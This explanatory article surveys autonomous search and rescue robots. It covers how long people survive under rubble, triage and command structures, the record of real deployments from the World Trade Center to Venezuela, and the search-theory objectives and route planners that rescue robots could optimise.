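# Specifying goals and triage for autonomous search and rescue robots

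## What do rescue robots do, and who tells them what to do?

Rescue robots are machines that search, measure, carry or dig at a disaster site, in places too dangerous, narrow or large for people to cover on their own. Most are drones (here, any uncrewed aircraft) or ground robots that move on wheels, tracks or legs, but boats and underwater vehicles also help after floods. The field began in 1995, when the Kobe earthquake in Japan and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City prompted laboratories to start work on rescue robots. The first widely known deployment was at the World Trade Center in 2001. According to *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues on the field around 2006, a person had steered every robot sent into a disaster up to then.

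Software has since taken over part of the work. It can plan a route, pick out people in camera images and estimate from a distance how badly they are hurt. Somebody has to tell the software what counts as success, and the people at a disaster site who might do that often want different things from it.

### The course of a rescue operation

Responders first survey the whole area. The *Canadian Urban Search and Rescue Team Standard* (Public Safety Canada, 2025), which follows United Nations practice, requires a team at this stage to keep moving, report quickly and leave rescues to others. Drones suit this survey because they cover ground fast and show blocked roads and stranded people. Assessment teams then go through the area sector by sector. The United Nations' International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG, 2020) has them sort collapsed structures into four categories: confirmed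 living casualties whom a team can get out in less than 12 hours (A), confirmed living casualties who will take longer (B), possible living casualties (C), and only dead (D). The time estimate lets coordinators send the larger teams to the harder sites.

Rescuers next search inside the rubble, using dogs and pole-mounted cameras that can see a few metres into a gap. Small ground robots can go further. At the World Trade Center, operators sent them into voids under a metre wide, which neither a person nor a dog could enter, and into somewhat wider ones that were still burning. Robots have less of an advantage in a street of damaged houses, because a dog can smell a person behind a closed door, whereas someone would have to break the door down for a robot.

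After detecting a sign of life, rescuers still have to work out where it came from. In Colombia in August 2026, three days after an earthquake, rescuers raised clenched fists to call for silence so they could listen for survivors in the rubble, as Associated Press' *Rescuers call for silence around earthquake rubble as window for survival narrows* (2026) describes. A second team normally confirms a find before digging starts. A robot can provide pictures and sound and, with the right sensor, detect traces of exhaled carbon dioxide. The diggers also need the person's position, and preferably the route to it and the kind of rubble along the way, but satellite positioning is unreliable inside a collapsed building.

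Then someone must assess the casualty. A robot may see a person but be unable to get close enough to take a pulse, so engineers want stand-off sensing, which measures a casualty's condition from a distance by camera, radar, thermal imaging or microphone. In 2006, no such sensor had been proven for this purpose. The US military research agency DARPA has since set up a competition to address the problem, the DARPA Triage Challenge, with its final event in November 2026. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* describes a scheme in which drones and ground robots make the first pass and flag casualties for urgent hands-on examination by medics.

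Freeing a trapped person usually takes four to ten hours, according to Murphy and colleagues, and treatment sometimes has to start sooner. Joseph Barbera, an emergency response expert quoted in Associated Press' *After an earthquake, how long can trapped people survive?* (2026), warns that toxins from crushed muscle can send people into shock once rescuers pull them out. While the person is still trapped, a robot might deliver fluids and medicine through narrow tubing or let a doctor outside talk with them. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues of research from 2014 to early 2018, also describes proposed machines that would force open narrow gaps or load an incapacitated person onto a stretcher.

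Evacuating people is harder in a collapsed building than on a battlefield. A robot can often drag a wounded soldier clear, but a person in a collapsed building may be pinned in a small space, and rescuers must remove the rubble and immobilise the spine before they move anyone. In real disasters, rescuers have mostly used ground robots to look and measure.

### How long people survive under rubble

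Survival depends mainly on the injury. *A Model for Evaluating Life Span Characteristics of Entrapped Occupants* (Ohta, Murakami and colleagues, 2004) sorts the people trapped in the 1995 Kobe earthquake into five groups and gives each a typical time to death without help.

| Condition | Typical survival without rescue | Assumed share of trapped people |
|---|---|---|
| Suffocation | 5–6 minutes | 2% |
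| Head or chest injury | 2–3 hours | 11% |
| Abdominal injury | 3–24 hours | 23% |
| Limb injury | 24 hours or more | 30% |
| No injury | about 3 days | 34% |

They then borrowed a formula that engineers use for the wearing out of machines, the Weibull function. The share of all trapped people still alive after *t* hours is

S(t) = Σ pᵢ · exp[−(t/Tᵢ)^3.71]

where pᵢ is the share of people in group *i* and Tᵢ is a time slightly longer than that group's average survival (3.3 hours for head and chest injuries, 66.5 hours for the uninjured). Ohta and colleagues summarise the result as 80% alive after one hour, 50% after half a day and almost nobody after a few days. The values that they print give a gentler curve at the start: about 98% after one hour, 74% after 12 hours, 48% after 24 and 9% after 72. They also chose the spread of each group's curve for simplicity, having little data on it. The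 general shape, with steep losses over the first day and a thin remainder on the third, is more trustworthy than any single point.

Rescue records fit that pattern. In three earthquakes in China, Italy and Armenia, 85–95% of the survivors whom rescuers extricated came out within 24 hours, according to a comparison cited in *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)*. *Evaluation of the demographic characteristics and general health status of earthquake survivors* covered 331 people in one district who had been under debris after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. About 85% had spent no more than eight hours there, and only seven people had spent two days or longer. These figures cover only survivors, so they leave out anyone who was alive on the second day but died because nobody reached them.

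Most of the early rescuers are not professionals. *Investigating Lushan Earthquake Victims' Individual Behavior Response and Rescue Organization* reports a survey after the earthquake in China in which 82% of the casualties had got out of the ruins by themselves and 1% had help from a professional team. *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake* estimates that local people in Kobe brought out 67% of those who needed rescue, or 45% if only half of the injured had been trapped. The city's fire department brought out 733 people alive and 1,159 dead.

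News reports often cite a 72-hour window for finding survivors, as CBS News' *Colombia earthquake search for survivors enters "final phase"* (2026) did in August, but this is a rule of thumb. *Surviving Collapsed Structure Entrapment after Earthquakes* (2012) examined 34 earthquakes between 1985 and 2004 and found media reports of rescues after the second day in 18 of them. The longest survival time in each of those 18 averaged 6.8 days, and the longest reliable case was 14 days. These record survival times reveal little about an ordinary casualty's odds on day five, but they explain why commanders find it hard to stop searching. *Earthquake victims in focus*, a study of intensive-care patients from the 2023 earthquakes, one of whom had spent 222 hours under rubble, recommends searching for at least ten days. However, the 34-earthquake study notes that searches usually continue for days after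 the last live rescue and can draw help away from survivors who were never trapped.

Survival and rescue times also depend on the type of building. In Kobe, people survived longer in collapsed concrete and steel buildings than in wooden ones, probably because spaces remained between beams and floors, but fire crews needed about 200 minutes at each concrete or steel site, compared with 115 for a detached wooden house. Time under rubble does not always determine the death toll. Long entrapment was not a major cause of death in the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, according to *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009*.

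By the time a robot arrives with a specialist team, neighbours have already pulled out most of the people near the surface. Those who remain are deep inside, often in large concrete buildings, and the ones still alive after a day tend to have limb injuries or no injuries. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 20% of survivors come from the interior of the rubble, although most casualties are often there. This gap is the main argument for sending in robots.

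### Triage, and the people at the site

Triage means sorting casualties by who should be helped first when there are too few helpers for all. Medics put each person into one of a few categories, which include those who need treatment at once, those who can wait, and the "expectant", whom the medic judges unlikely to survive with the care available. A casualty rated less urgent than they are (undertriage) may die as a result, while one rated more urgent than they are (overtriage) takes a medic away from somebody else. The right category depends on the care available as well as the injury, so a casualty who is expectant when two medics are on site might be the first priority if there were twenty.

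The incident commander is in charge of the whole response. In the Canadian system, a search and rescue team has its own leader, who reports to the incident commander (or to the agency that sent the team) and turns the general aims into a team plan. Under this leader, a search team leader manages the search and supervises the dog handlers and the technical search specialists, who use cameras and listening devices and mark where casualties are. The medics, who belong to a separate branch, look after both the team and the casualties it is digging out, and hand those casualties over to the local health service.

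The robot operator has no settled place in this structure. Public Safety Canada defines 18 positions, none of which is robot operator. The nearest is the technical search specialist, which would put the operator under the search team leader, but a robot's pictures also interest the medic and the structural engineer. The operator may also be several people. Around 2006, a single robot needed two or three, and a drone flying close to damaged buildings needed a pilot, someone to run the camera and a flight director to watch for danger. Few urban searches use several robots together, and *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) still lists organisational constraints, legal responsibility and the need for plans that people can audit against their agency's protocols among the reasons.

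### Degrees of autonomy

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a Florida team used it to check the ground floor of an apartment building in Biloxi, Mississippi, that was unsafe to enter. The team had no dog and was unsure whether a trapped person could shout back. It sent in a small tracked robot, whose camera showed that nobody was there. Teleoperation requires the operator's full attention and a reliable radio link with enough capacity for video.

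In shared autonomy, the operator and the robot each decide some things, or both contribute to a single action. A simple form is guarded motion, where the pilot steers and the software blocks any movement that would cause a collision. Murphy and colleagues saw the need for it when they flew a small helicopter drone one to three metres from storm-damaged buildings. Newer assistance functions let a robot explore under supervision, or help the operator with climbing and grasping. According to *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a report from a German rescue robotics task force, there is still a significant gap between research robots and those a fire brigade can buy.

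A fully autonomous robot carries out its task without a person controlling it. In *GLIDE* (2025), an experimental system, one drone surveys the site, detects possible casualties with its onboard computer and sends their coordinates to a ground robot, while another drone scouts the terrain for the ground robot's route. Because the surveying drone sends short messages instead of video, the system needs far less radio capacity than teleoperation.

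Researchers disagree about how autonomous rescue robots should be. After Hurricane Katrina, responders had drones that could follow a preset route by themselves, but they preferred to steer. Murphy and colleagues took this as a sign that control would not eventually become fully autonomous. A decade later, Delmerico and colleagues saw operators moving steadily away from low-level control. In studies of ground robots inside collapsed buildings, only 44% of the operator's activity directly involved navigation, so a robot that drives itself still leaves the operator with more than half of the work. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) points out that people also still choose where a robot starts and interpret the data it collects.

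### Four decisions

An operator with a live view can settle questions as they come up during the mission, but the more the software does alone, the more of those questions someone has to answer beforehand.

Somebody must decide what a rescue robot should look for. Its planner needs an objective, which is the quantity it is built to maximise. A robot that maximises the area it has mapped will take a different path from one that maximises the number of living people it finds. Somebody must also decide whom to rank first when there are several casualties, and whose orders the robot follows, because the incident commander, the search team leader and the medic can all have a reason to redirect it.

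The last decision is what a robot should do after a lost link, when it can no longer exchange data with its operator. Only a standing order can help then, meaning an instruction given before the mission that holds until someone with authority changes it. If no one has given such an order, the robot falls back on its default behavior. At the World Trade Center, a robot that lost its radio connection stopped where it was, and responders lost it for good when its safety rope broke as they tried to pull it out.

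Suppose that an apartment block has collapsed overnight and a tracked robot drives in under the stairwell, with orders to map the voids on the ground floor. Its microphone picks up knocking on the left, and its thermal camera shows a person lying still on the right. The mapping order doesn't cover either. The person knocking is certainly alive and may be able to wait, while the other may be close to death or already dead. The medic asks the operator to hold the robot beside the still figure long enough to measure breathing, but the search team leader wants it to go towards the knocking so that the diggers know where to start. The concrete cuts off the robot's signal before the operator answers either of them.

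The robot could finish its map, stay with one casualty, look for the other, or drive back to where the radio last worked and report both. A human assessment team that finds a living casualty halfway through its sector faces a similar choice. Under the Canadian standard, the team may call in others for the rescue or stay and make sure someone else completes the sector, depending on the situation and its brief. If its radio fails, the team can also send one member back with the news and leave another with the casualty, which a single robot cannot do.

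## What have robots been asked to do in real disasters, and how did it go?

Robots have rarely found anyone alive in real disasters, so they have rarely had to choose between casualties. They have mostly inspected buildings, measured hazards and checked whether particular spaces were empty.

Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, keeps a count of robot deployments to disasters. She works with the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), whose members take robots to disasters. CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (November 2015) reported deployments to 47 or more disasters in 15 countries since 2001. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* lists 49 disasters in 17 countries after the World Trade Center, 24 of them with ground robots. By July 2017 the figure had passed 50, according to Robohub's *Robots to the rescue!*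 (2017).

These figures count disasters, so a single drone flight counts as much as months of work inside a reactor building, whether or not the robot achieved anything. Much of the detail also comes from one group, CRASAR, which took part in 15 of 35 documented deployments and formally analysed nine others, according to *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019). The people who deployed the robots therefore wrote much of the evidence on how well the robots worked, although they have been frank about breakdowns.

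### The World Trade Center, 2001

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) lists four tasks for the robots in New York: finding casualties, finding faster routes for crews to dig, inspecting structures and detecting hazardous materials. The digging routes mattered a great deal while there was still hope of survivors. The towers had collapsed almost flat, leaving few spaces above street level where anyone could have survived. Rescuers therefore wanted a quick way into the basements, but they could not plan one without seeing inside the rubble.

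Responders used three of the seventeen available robot models on the rubble between 11 and 21 September. A robot had to fit on the bus from the rescue teams' base four miles away, and the teams preferred machines that were easy to drive. They usually chose a shoebox-sized tracked robot that received power and commands through a cable. The robots routinely went 5–20 metres into the pile, whereas a camera on a pole could see about two metres in.

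For the first two days, each robot team talked to a sector chief or another authority on the pile, who sent it to a particular void. After 13 September, when the authorities restricted access, federal search and rescue teams asked for robots when they needed them and mostly took CRASAR's operators along.

Responders called the robots out eight times but used them only four times, in eight voids. The average visit lasted under seven minutes. On one 12-hour shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. Both of its robots broke down during the shift, and two members had to go back to base for a spare, which they took apart to repair them. Responders used the robots so little partly because many rescue teams had never heard of such small ones, but mainly because of safety rules, which also kept human searchers off the pile for whole shifts.

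The robots found about ten sets of remains and no survivors. Murphy still judged the deployment a success, mainly because rescuers accepted the robots. She conceded that finding remains matters little to people who measure a search by the survivors it finds.

A later study of the robots' video found that something, often the loose paper that filled the voids, blocked the camera for 18% of an average run. The robot spent about 9% of a run stuck on top of debris or in the wrong configuration for the ground. Heat in the rubble made thermal cameras useless. The wireless robot that responders never recovered had begun to drop its signal within a seven-minute run.

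The most worrying error, overlooking remains that the camera has recorded, is harder to count. Inside one hollow steel beam, a robot's camera showed three sets of remains. Several rescue team members watched the footage repeatedly and identified only one. Firefighters in Florida spotted the other two when they reviewed the tape. The robot had reached the right place and its camera had worked, but the rescue team members were tired and looking at an unfamiliar scene.

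From 24 September, when there was little chance of finding survivors, the city's construction department used robots to inspect the foundation wall and check for explosive gases. Those runs lasted longer because the work was detailed and less urgent.

### Collapses, a mudslide and a mine

Ground robots did worse in some of the disasters that followed. In January 2005 a mudslide buried houses in La Conchita, California, and a search dog indicated that someone might be inside a crushed house. CRASAR sent in a tracked robot, which failed within two minutes when a root pulled off one of its tracks. On its second run, in another house, thick carpet pulled off a track within four minutes. Murphy and colleagues blame a track design meant for smooth ventilation ducts, and admit that neither the manufacturer nor CRASAR had tested it in realistic conditions. The same model worked well on a linoleum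 floor in Biloxi after Hurricane Katrina.

After an explosion in a coal mine at Sago, West Virginia, in January 2006, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration sent in a bomb-disposal robot weighing over 500 kilograms. The air was full of carbon monoxide and methane, and a robot could enter faster than a person in a sealed suit. The robot got stuck on rails after about 700 metres. The miners were roughly three kilometres from the surface, and twelve of them died. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) reports that debris kept ground robots from advancing after a building collapsed in Cologne in 2009.

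Drones have since become the standard tool. After half of a 12-storey apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers flew one past the upper floors of the part still standing (photograph in Texas A&M University, 2021). Murphy said afterwards that ground robots were still at about the level of 20 years before. She put this down to money. Building collapses are rare, so there is little to gain from developing robots for them, and a ground robot typically costs $50,000 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000.

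### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 to the present

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed robots to check conditions in buildings too radioactive for people to work in, not to search for survivors. In April it sent in PackBots, small tracked robots developed for the military, to measure radiation, temperature and oxygen. Rescue teams in New York had turned down an early version of the PackBot because it was plainly still a prototype. According to the US National Science Foundation article *Robots to the rescue*, Murphy belonged to a team that flew drones to measure radiation and inspect the damaged reactors. TEPCO also used a Japanese robot called Quince, but lost it inside a reactor building after its communication cable broke.

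The work has since moved into the steel vessels around the reactors, where TEPCO has to find and eventually remove the melted fuel. Robots got stuck there in 2015 and 2017. In July 2017, a swimming robot photographed what looked like melted fuel under one reactor. In November 2024, a remotely operated telescopic device brought out the first sample, which weighed less than a gram.

The robot deployment at Fukushima is the longest and most varied in any disaster, but it is a poor guide to searching for people. Engineers there could build a robot for a single task, rehearse for months and send another if it failed, whereas a team at a collapsed building has only hours and must use the equipment it brought.

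### Churches, a harbour and a valve

After the 2012 earthquakes in the Emilia-Romagna region of Italy, a research team working within the fire brigade flew a drone around a church tower to assess structural damage and drove a ground robot inside a dome to check the condition of the religious artifacts. After the 2016 earthquake at Amatrice, robots produced 3D models of two damaged churches, inside and out, so that engineers could plan how to prop them up. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*, by Surmann, Daun and colleagues, traces both missions to research projects in which the scientists and firefighters had already worked together.

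The German center copied that arrangement. In its exercises a firefighter commands the mission and researchers drive the robots. The first of its recent missions was requested by the Berlin police, who wanted drones to help investigate a factory fire in February 2021 because the authorities had banned entry to the building.

Some of the clearest successes have been in tasks with a definite result and an alternative to compare it with. After the 2011 tsunami, CRASAR used marine robots to inspect a Japanese fishing port, which allowed it to reopen. The robots took four hours. Divers would have needed two weeks, and none were available until more than six months later, when the port would have missed the salmon season. After a mudslide at Oso, Washington, in 2014, drones took seven hours to gather geological and water data that would normally take two to four days to get from satellites. Responders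 used the data to protect themselves against further slides and flooding. CRASAR supplied these comparisons while arguing that it is unethical not to use robots, so they are probably among its best cases.

The chemical plant mission in *Lessons from the Field* had an even narrower goal, which was to turn a valve by at least 45 degrees. In November 2024, two weeks after a fire, a damaged reactor in Germany held an explosive gas that a shock could set off. Opening the valve would let in another gas to make the reactor safe. The task force chose a robot small enough for people to carry up the stairs, practised on a similar valve in another building, and had the company's locksmiths make an extension for the robot's arm. Operators more than 200 metres away drove the robot to the valve in about ten minutes and opened it, while a member of the plant's crisis team told them which reactor and valve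 to look for.

The researchers left behind software that could have mapped the building and driven the robot to a chosen point, because the module that ran it was not sealed against the corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link they had no time to set up. They also gave up on flying a drone indoors for a second view because its radio signal could not get through the walls. Another drone filmed a flowmeter outside, and the footage confirmed that the gas was going in.

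### Snake robots in Mexico City and Venezuela

Three days after the earthquake that struck Mexico City on 19 September 2017, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University put a snake robot into a collapsed apartment building. The robot is a thin, jointed machine with a camera at the front, and it can go around bends that a camera on a stick cannot. Matt Travers, who operated it, told IEEE Spectrum (2017) that Mexican Red Cross workers watched it move for a couple of minutes and then decided when and where to use it.

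*Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (2018) reports that a snake robot gave rescuers a view into two voids that ordinary search cameras could not reach and confirmed that an open area inside the building was unoccupied. It found no survivors. The researchers spent three days with one Red Cross team and used the robot once. The team used its own listening equipment only twice, so the robot was used not much less often than the standard tools. Rescuers mostly asked for microphones and speakers on the robot, because sound carries through concrete, while a camera shows only what is in front of it.

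The laboratory deployed its robots again after two earthquakes hit northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, had read about the Mexico City mission online and contacted the researchers, who had not been called in by a commander. They were in Miami with their robots within 24 hours. Between 30 June and 3 July, they searched several sites in the city of La Guaira alongside the Red Cross and rescue teams from several countries. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that equipment failed and no survivors were found, but adds that confirming that a site was empty helped the crews and reassured families.

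The team started work six days after the earthquakes. By then, almost nobody is still alive on the survival curve that Ohta and colleagues drew from Kobe, so even a perfect robot would probably have found no one. The result is therefore better evidence of how robots reach a disaster than of whether they can spot a living person.

### Drones since 2023

Recent deployments have mostly involved drones, and many were for tasks other than finding people. After the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, Turkish military drones surveyed the damage. In January 2024, after an earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, drones carried medicine to a shelter that the earthquake had cut off, and small drones flew inside damaged buildings.

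In the 2026 floods in Guangxi, China, drones restored mobile phone coverage and robotic boats replaced rescuers in dangerous water, according to China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026). Nepal ran its first test of a drone carrying 220 pounds (100 kilograms) four days after a flood in August and asked other countries for more of them, while China already had 47 in the air, according to DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026).

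After the Myanmar earthquake in March 2025, a team from Singapore searched rubble with live cockroaches but found no survivors. The cockroaches carried small infrared cameras, and operators steered them with electrodes.

Only one report, from Venezuela, comes close to describing a robot finding a living casualty under rubble. The drone company Xtend sent a team there after the government approached it, and the team joined Los Topos Tlatelolco, a Mexican rescue brigade. One drone worked outdoors while a smaller one flew into rooms and stairwells. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* cites local reports that the two drones helped the brigade rescue a man who had been trapped between a roof and a collapsed wall for 72 hours.

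"Helped" could mean that a drone detected the man or that it showed rescuers a way to him after somebody had heard him. The newspaper's description of the drones also relies heavily on the company. Commercial UAV News lists thermal cameras among the ways drones can find survivors, but for La Guaira it describes only what they "would have been" able to do.

### How often robots found someone alive

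The deployments described here sort roughly as follows. Some appear more than once because the robots did several jobs.

| Task | Where | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Search by ground robot for living people | World Trade Center, La Conchita, Biloxi, Sago, Mexico City, La Guaira | 6 |
| Inspection or mapping of structures and terrain | World Trade Center, Fukushima, the tsunami-hit port, Emilia, Amatrice, Oso, Surfside, Berlin, Türkiye, Noto | 10 |
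| Measurement of radiation or gas | World Trade Center, Fukushima | 2 |

No ground robot found a living person in any of the six searches. As of about 2006, Murphy and colleagues knew of no disaster in which any robot had found one. The Venezuelan rescue may be an exception, though a drone made it rather than a ground robot.

Six searches are too few to show that ground robots cannot find survivors. In Biloxi, there was nobody to find. At La Conchita, the six people searchers thought were missing were on vacation in another state. At the World Trade Center, the collapse had left few spaces where people could survive, and in La Guaira, the robots arrived late. A breakdown clearly ended the search only at La Conchita and Sago.

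Drones have a better chance in the open. In 2014, a pilot flying a drone about 200 feet (60 metres) above a large field found a man who had been missing for three days, dehydrated and stumbling. TheBlaze (2014) reports that the pilot covered in minutes an area that would have taken hundreds of searchers hours. However, this was a missing-person case rather than a disaster, and the man was upright and in plain view.

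### What responders wanted to know

In most of these cases, people sent the robot in to answer a specific question. Rescuers in New York wanted to know whether a void led down to the basement, and the Florida team in Biloxi wanted to know whether anyone was on the ground floor. The engineers at Amatrice needed to know the shape of two churches. Few responders asked a robot to explore a site and report whatever it found.

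Murphy concluded from her fieldwork that rescuers would use robots much like dogs. An operator carries the robot to a place other rescuers have already picked, puts it in, goes through the pictures with them and moves on. She thought that releasing a swarm of hundreds of small robots to search a rubble pile by themselves was impractical and would clash with the way rescue teams are organised. Speed also mattered, because rescuers in New York walked away from robots that took too long to start. The operators therefore kept the robots switched on and cut the time between a request to look somewhere and a picture to under two minutes.

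The people who need information from a robot are often not the ones driving it. In *Professor Robin Murphy*, an article in Uncrewed Systems Technology, Murphy said construction engineers must also see the robot's pictures, because they have to work out how to free a survivor.

These deployments are weak evidence that responders do not want autonomous search. The robots they used most in New York could not accept commands from a computer, so nobody could have asked them to search alone. At the German chemical plant, the operators wanted the robot to drive itself to the valve, but that option was not available. The best evidence of a real preference is that responders chose to steer their drones after Hurricane Katrina, but that was in 2005, with early drones and people who had never used one.

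Several robot searches found nobody, including those of the ground floor in Biloxi and the open area in Mexico City. A negative result lets a crew move to another building, where they may save someone, but if the result is wrong, they leave a living person behind. The remains that rescuers overlooked in the steel beam show how easily this could happen, even when the robot has a clear view. An objective that rewards a robot for clearing spaces quickly would have to account for the risk of missing someone.

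### Whether robots have ranked casualties

Researchers sometimes say that robots have rarely had to rank casualties in a real disaster. The cases above support this, since no robot in them sorted people by the urgency of their injuries. The simplest explanation is that ranking requires at least two living casualties within range of the robot's sensors, and the ground robots never found a living casualty.

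Some deployments involved ranking places. After Katrina, the US Department of Defense flew a drone over New Orleans to find which areas still needed help. Gonzalez hoped the snake robots would help rescuers in Venezuela decide which sites to search first. Software has begun to do some of this sorting, but for property. Murphy and Thomas Manzini, quoted in NDTV's *Drone Rescue*, point to recent successes in using it to assess building and road damage from drone images after hurricanes. They say AI "could be valuable" in the search for missing people.

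Around 2006, Murphy and colleagues proposed using drones to show responders who needs immediate evacuation after a natural disaster and who can stay where they are longer. Responders may already use drones this way without recording it. A commander who sees two groups of stranded people on a drone's video and sends the boat to one of them first has made a triage decision.

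## What should a search robot try to maximise?

A commander choosing where to send a boat first weighs how many people are in each place, how badly off they are and how long the trip will take. A robot that plans its own route needs that judgement as a number its software can calculate for each possible route. Most research on search planning has used the chance of finding someone, which is easier to calculate than the number of lives saved but sometimes leads to a different route.

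### The chance of finding someone

Search theory grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on that problem, set out the theory in a 1946 report. It starts from a multiplication:

P(success) = P(present) × P(detected if present)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a casualty is in a stairwell, and an 80% chance that a robot's camera would detect them if they were. Searching the stairwell then has a 40% chance of success. Information from neighbours, the time of day and how the building is used all help to estimate how likely the casualty is to be there. The chance of detection depends on the sensor, the rubble and how long the robot stays.

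Searching an area for longer brings diminishing returns. For a searcher who covers the area haphazardly, Koopman's formula for the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the amount of ground swept divided by the size of the area. Sweeping an amount of ground equal to the whole area gives a 63% chance, because some sweeps overlap, and sweeping twice as much gives 86%. It can therefore make sense to leave before the search is complete.

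A search that finds nobody also changes the odds. In the stairwell example, the robot can come back with nothing for two reasons. Either the casualty was there and the camera missed them (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), or the casualty was somewhere else all along (0.5). The new chance that they are in the stairwell is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167

and the chance that they are elsewhere rises to 0.833. This is Bayes' rule, and for any starting probability p and detection chance d it gives p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). A second look at the stairwell would have only a 13% chance of success. If "elsewhere" is a single room that is just as easy to search, looking there has a 67% chance.

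Searchers have used this reasoning to find the wreck of the submarine USS *Scorpion* and the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447. Missing people, unlike wrecks, often need to be found quickly, so *A^SAR* (Mugford and Gammell, 2025) plans drone searches to minimise the average time to detection. Suppose someone is in one of two rooms, with a 60% chance for one and 40% for the other, and a robot with a perfect sensor takes ten minutes to search each. The robot will find the person whichever room it searches first, but the average time to detection is 14 minutes if it starts with the likelier room and 16 if it starts with the other.

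### From people found to lives saved

Average detection time still treats everyone alike. To maximise lives saved, a planner also has to include how much good it does a person to be found:

Expected lives saved = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ · (survival if found − survival if not found)

The sum runs over everyone who may be in the areas the robot searches, where pᵢ is the chance that person *i* is there and dᵢ is the chance that the robot detects them. The term in brackets is the survival gain. It is small for someone who will live anyway, such as a person with a sprained wrist, and for someone beyond help. It is also small for a badly hurt person whom neighbours are about to reach. Medics face a similar question when they rank the casualties they have found.

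The gain also changes with time, much faster for some victims than for others. In Ohta and colleagues' survival curves from the Kobe earthquake, 86% of trapped people with head or chest injuries are alive after two hours, but only 50% after three. Among the uninjured, survival falls by less than half a percentage point between the 24th hour and the 25th. In the first hours, a robot that aims to save lives would therefore hurry towards places where it expects severe injuries, but on the second day it could search more thoroughly.

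After a robot finds someone, digging them out still takes hours. On the same curves, a person with a head injury whom a robot finds after two hours would almost certainly die before the diggers reached them. The gain from finding that person is close to zero unless a medic can treat them inside the rubble. The right figure therefore depends on which medics and diggers are available, and someone has to revise it when that changes.

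False alarms matter too, because they divert rescuers. The planner in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) gives each type of terrain two probabilities, one for detecting a casualty who is there and one for reporting a casualty who isn't. At a collapsed building, a false report can lead to a second team being sent to confirm it and perhaps a crew starting to dig. A full count of lives saved would subtract the lives those people could have saved elsewhere.

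### Planning a route

A robot can rarely visit every place before its battery runs out, so its planner must choose which places to skip and in what order to visit the rest. Mathematicians call this the orienteering problem, after the sport, and *Orienteering Problem with Uncertain Time-Varying Rewards* (2026) traces it to a 1984 paper by Tsiligirides. Each place has a reward and takes some time to reach and search. The planner tries to collect the largest total reward within the time available.

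In a rescue, the reward would be the expected number of lives saved at each place, which shrinks as the minutes pass. The planner then has to maximise

Σ rᵢ(tᵢ), subject to total travel and search time ≤ battery time

where tᵢ is the moment when the robot finishes place *i* and rᵢ(tᵢ) is what the place is still worth by then. *A survey of the orienteering problem* (2025) lists work on rewards that decrease and on places that are open only during certain hours. *Orienteering Problem with Uncertain Time-Varying Rewards* adds rewards that change unpredictably, though for everyday service robots. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016) covers another risk familiar from real disasters, that a robot never comes back. The survivors in its title are the robots.

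These problems are hard because the number of possible routes grows very quickly with the size of the map. An exact method from 1984 for searchers who can move only between neighbouring cells worked on grids of about three by three. Most planners since then find good routes but give no bound on how far those routes are from the best one.

Mugford and Gammell's planner does guarantee the best route or, if the user wants to save time, one within a set margin of the best. It builds routes step by step and gives each unfinished route an optimistic score, calculated as if the drone could jump to any cell it would have time to reach. It always extends the most promising route and drops any whose optimistic score cannot beat the best complete route so far.

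They tested it on four simulated searches at sea, using drift software that rescue professionals use. Its detection-time score was on average 39% better than that of parallel lines drawn by a certified search planner, and 3% better than that of a leading rival program. It took between one and 35 seconds to find the best route, and a tenth of a second to find one about 1% worse. They then let a manikin drift on Lake Ontario for an hour and sent a drone along the planned route. The drone reached the manikin after 150 seconds. This was a single trial on open water with a known starting point, so it is good evidence that the planner works at sea but very little evidence that it would work in rubble.

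Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, plan routes for several drones at once. Their software runs several search methods in parallel and lets each restart from the best routes the others have found. In simulation, it found 56% of the casualties. A simple rule that always sends the drone to the place with the highest ratio of probability to time found 49% and needed 44% more observations. Replanning during the flight brought no measurable benefit, probably because the total computing time was fixed and each new plan got a smaller share of it.

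One of their experiments shows how much the choice of objective can matter. They kept the same ten-place map and changed what the planner optimised. When a single drone maximised the probability it collected on a full battery, it found 80% of the casualties. When it instead minimised distance, subject to collecting at least 10% of the probability, it found 5%. It made 126 observations and replanned 64 times, the most that the test allowed, because each plan was the shortest trip that met the minimum. With the minimum raised to 90%, it found 65%. A single drone did best, finding 92%, when it maximised probability for the first half of the mission and minimised distance in the second. With three drones, maximising probability throughout did best, at 94%.

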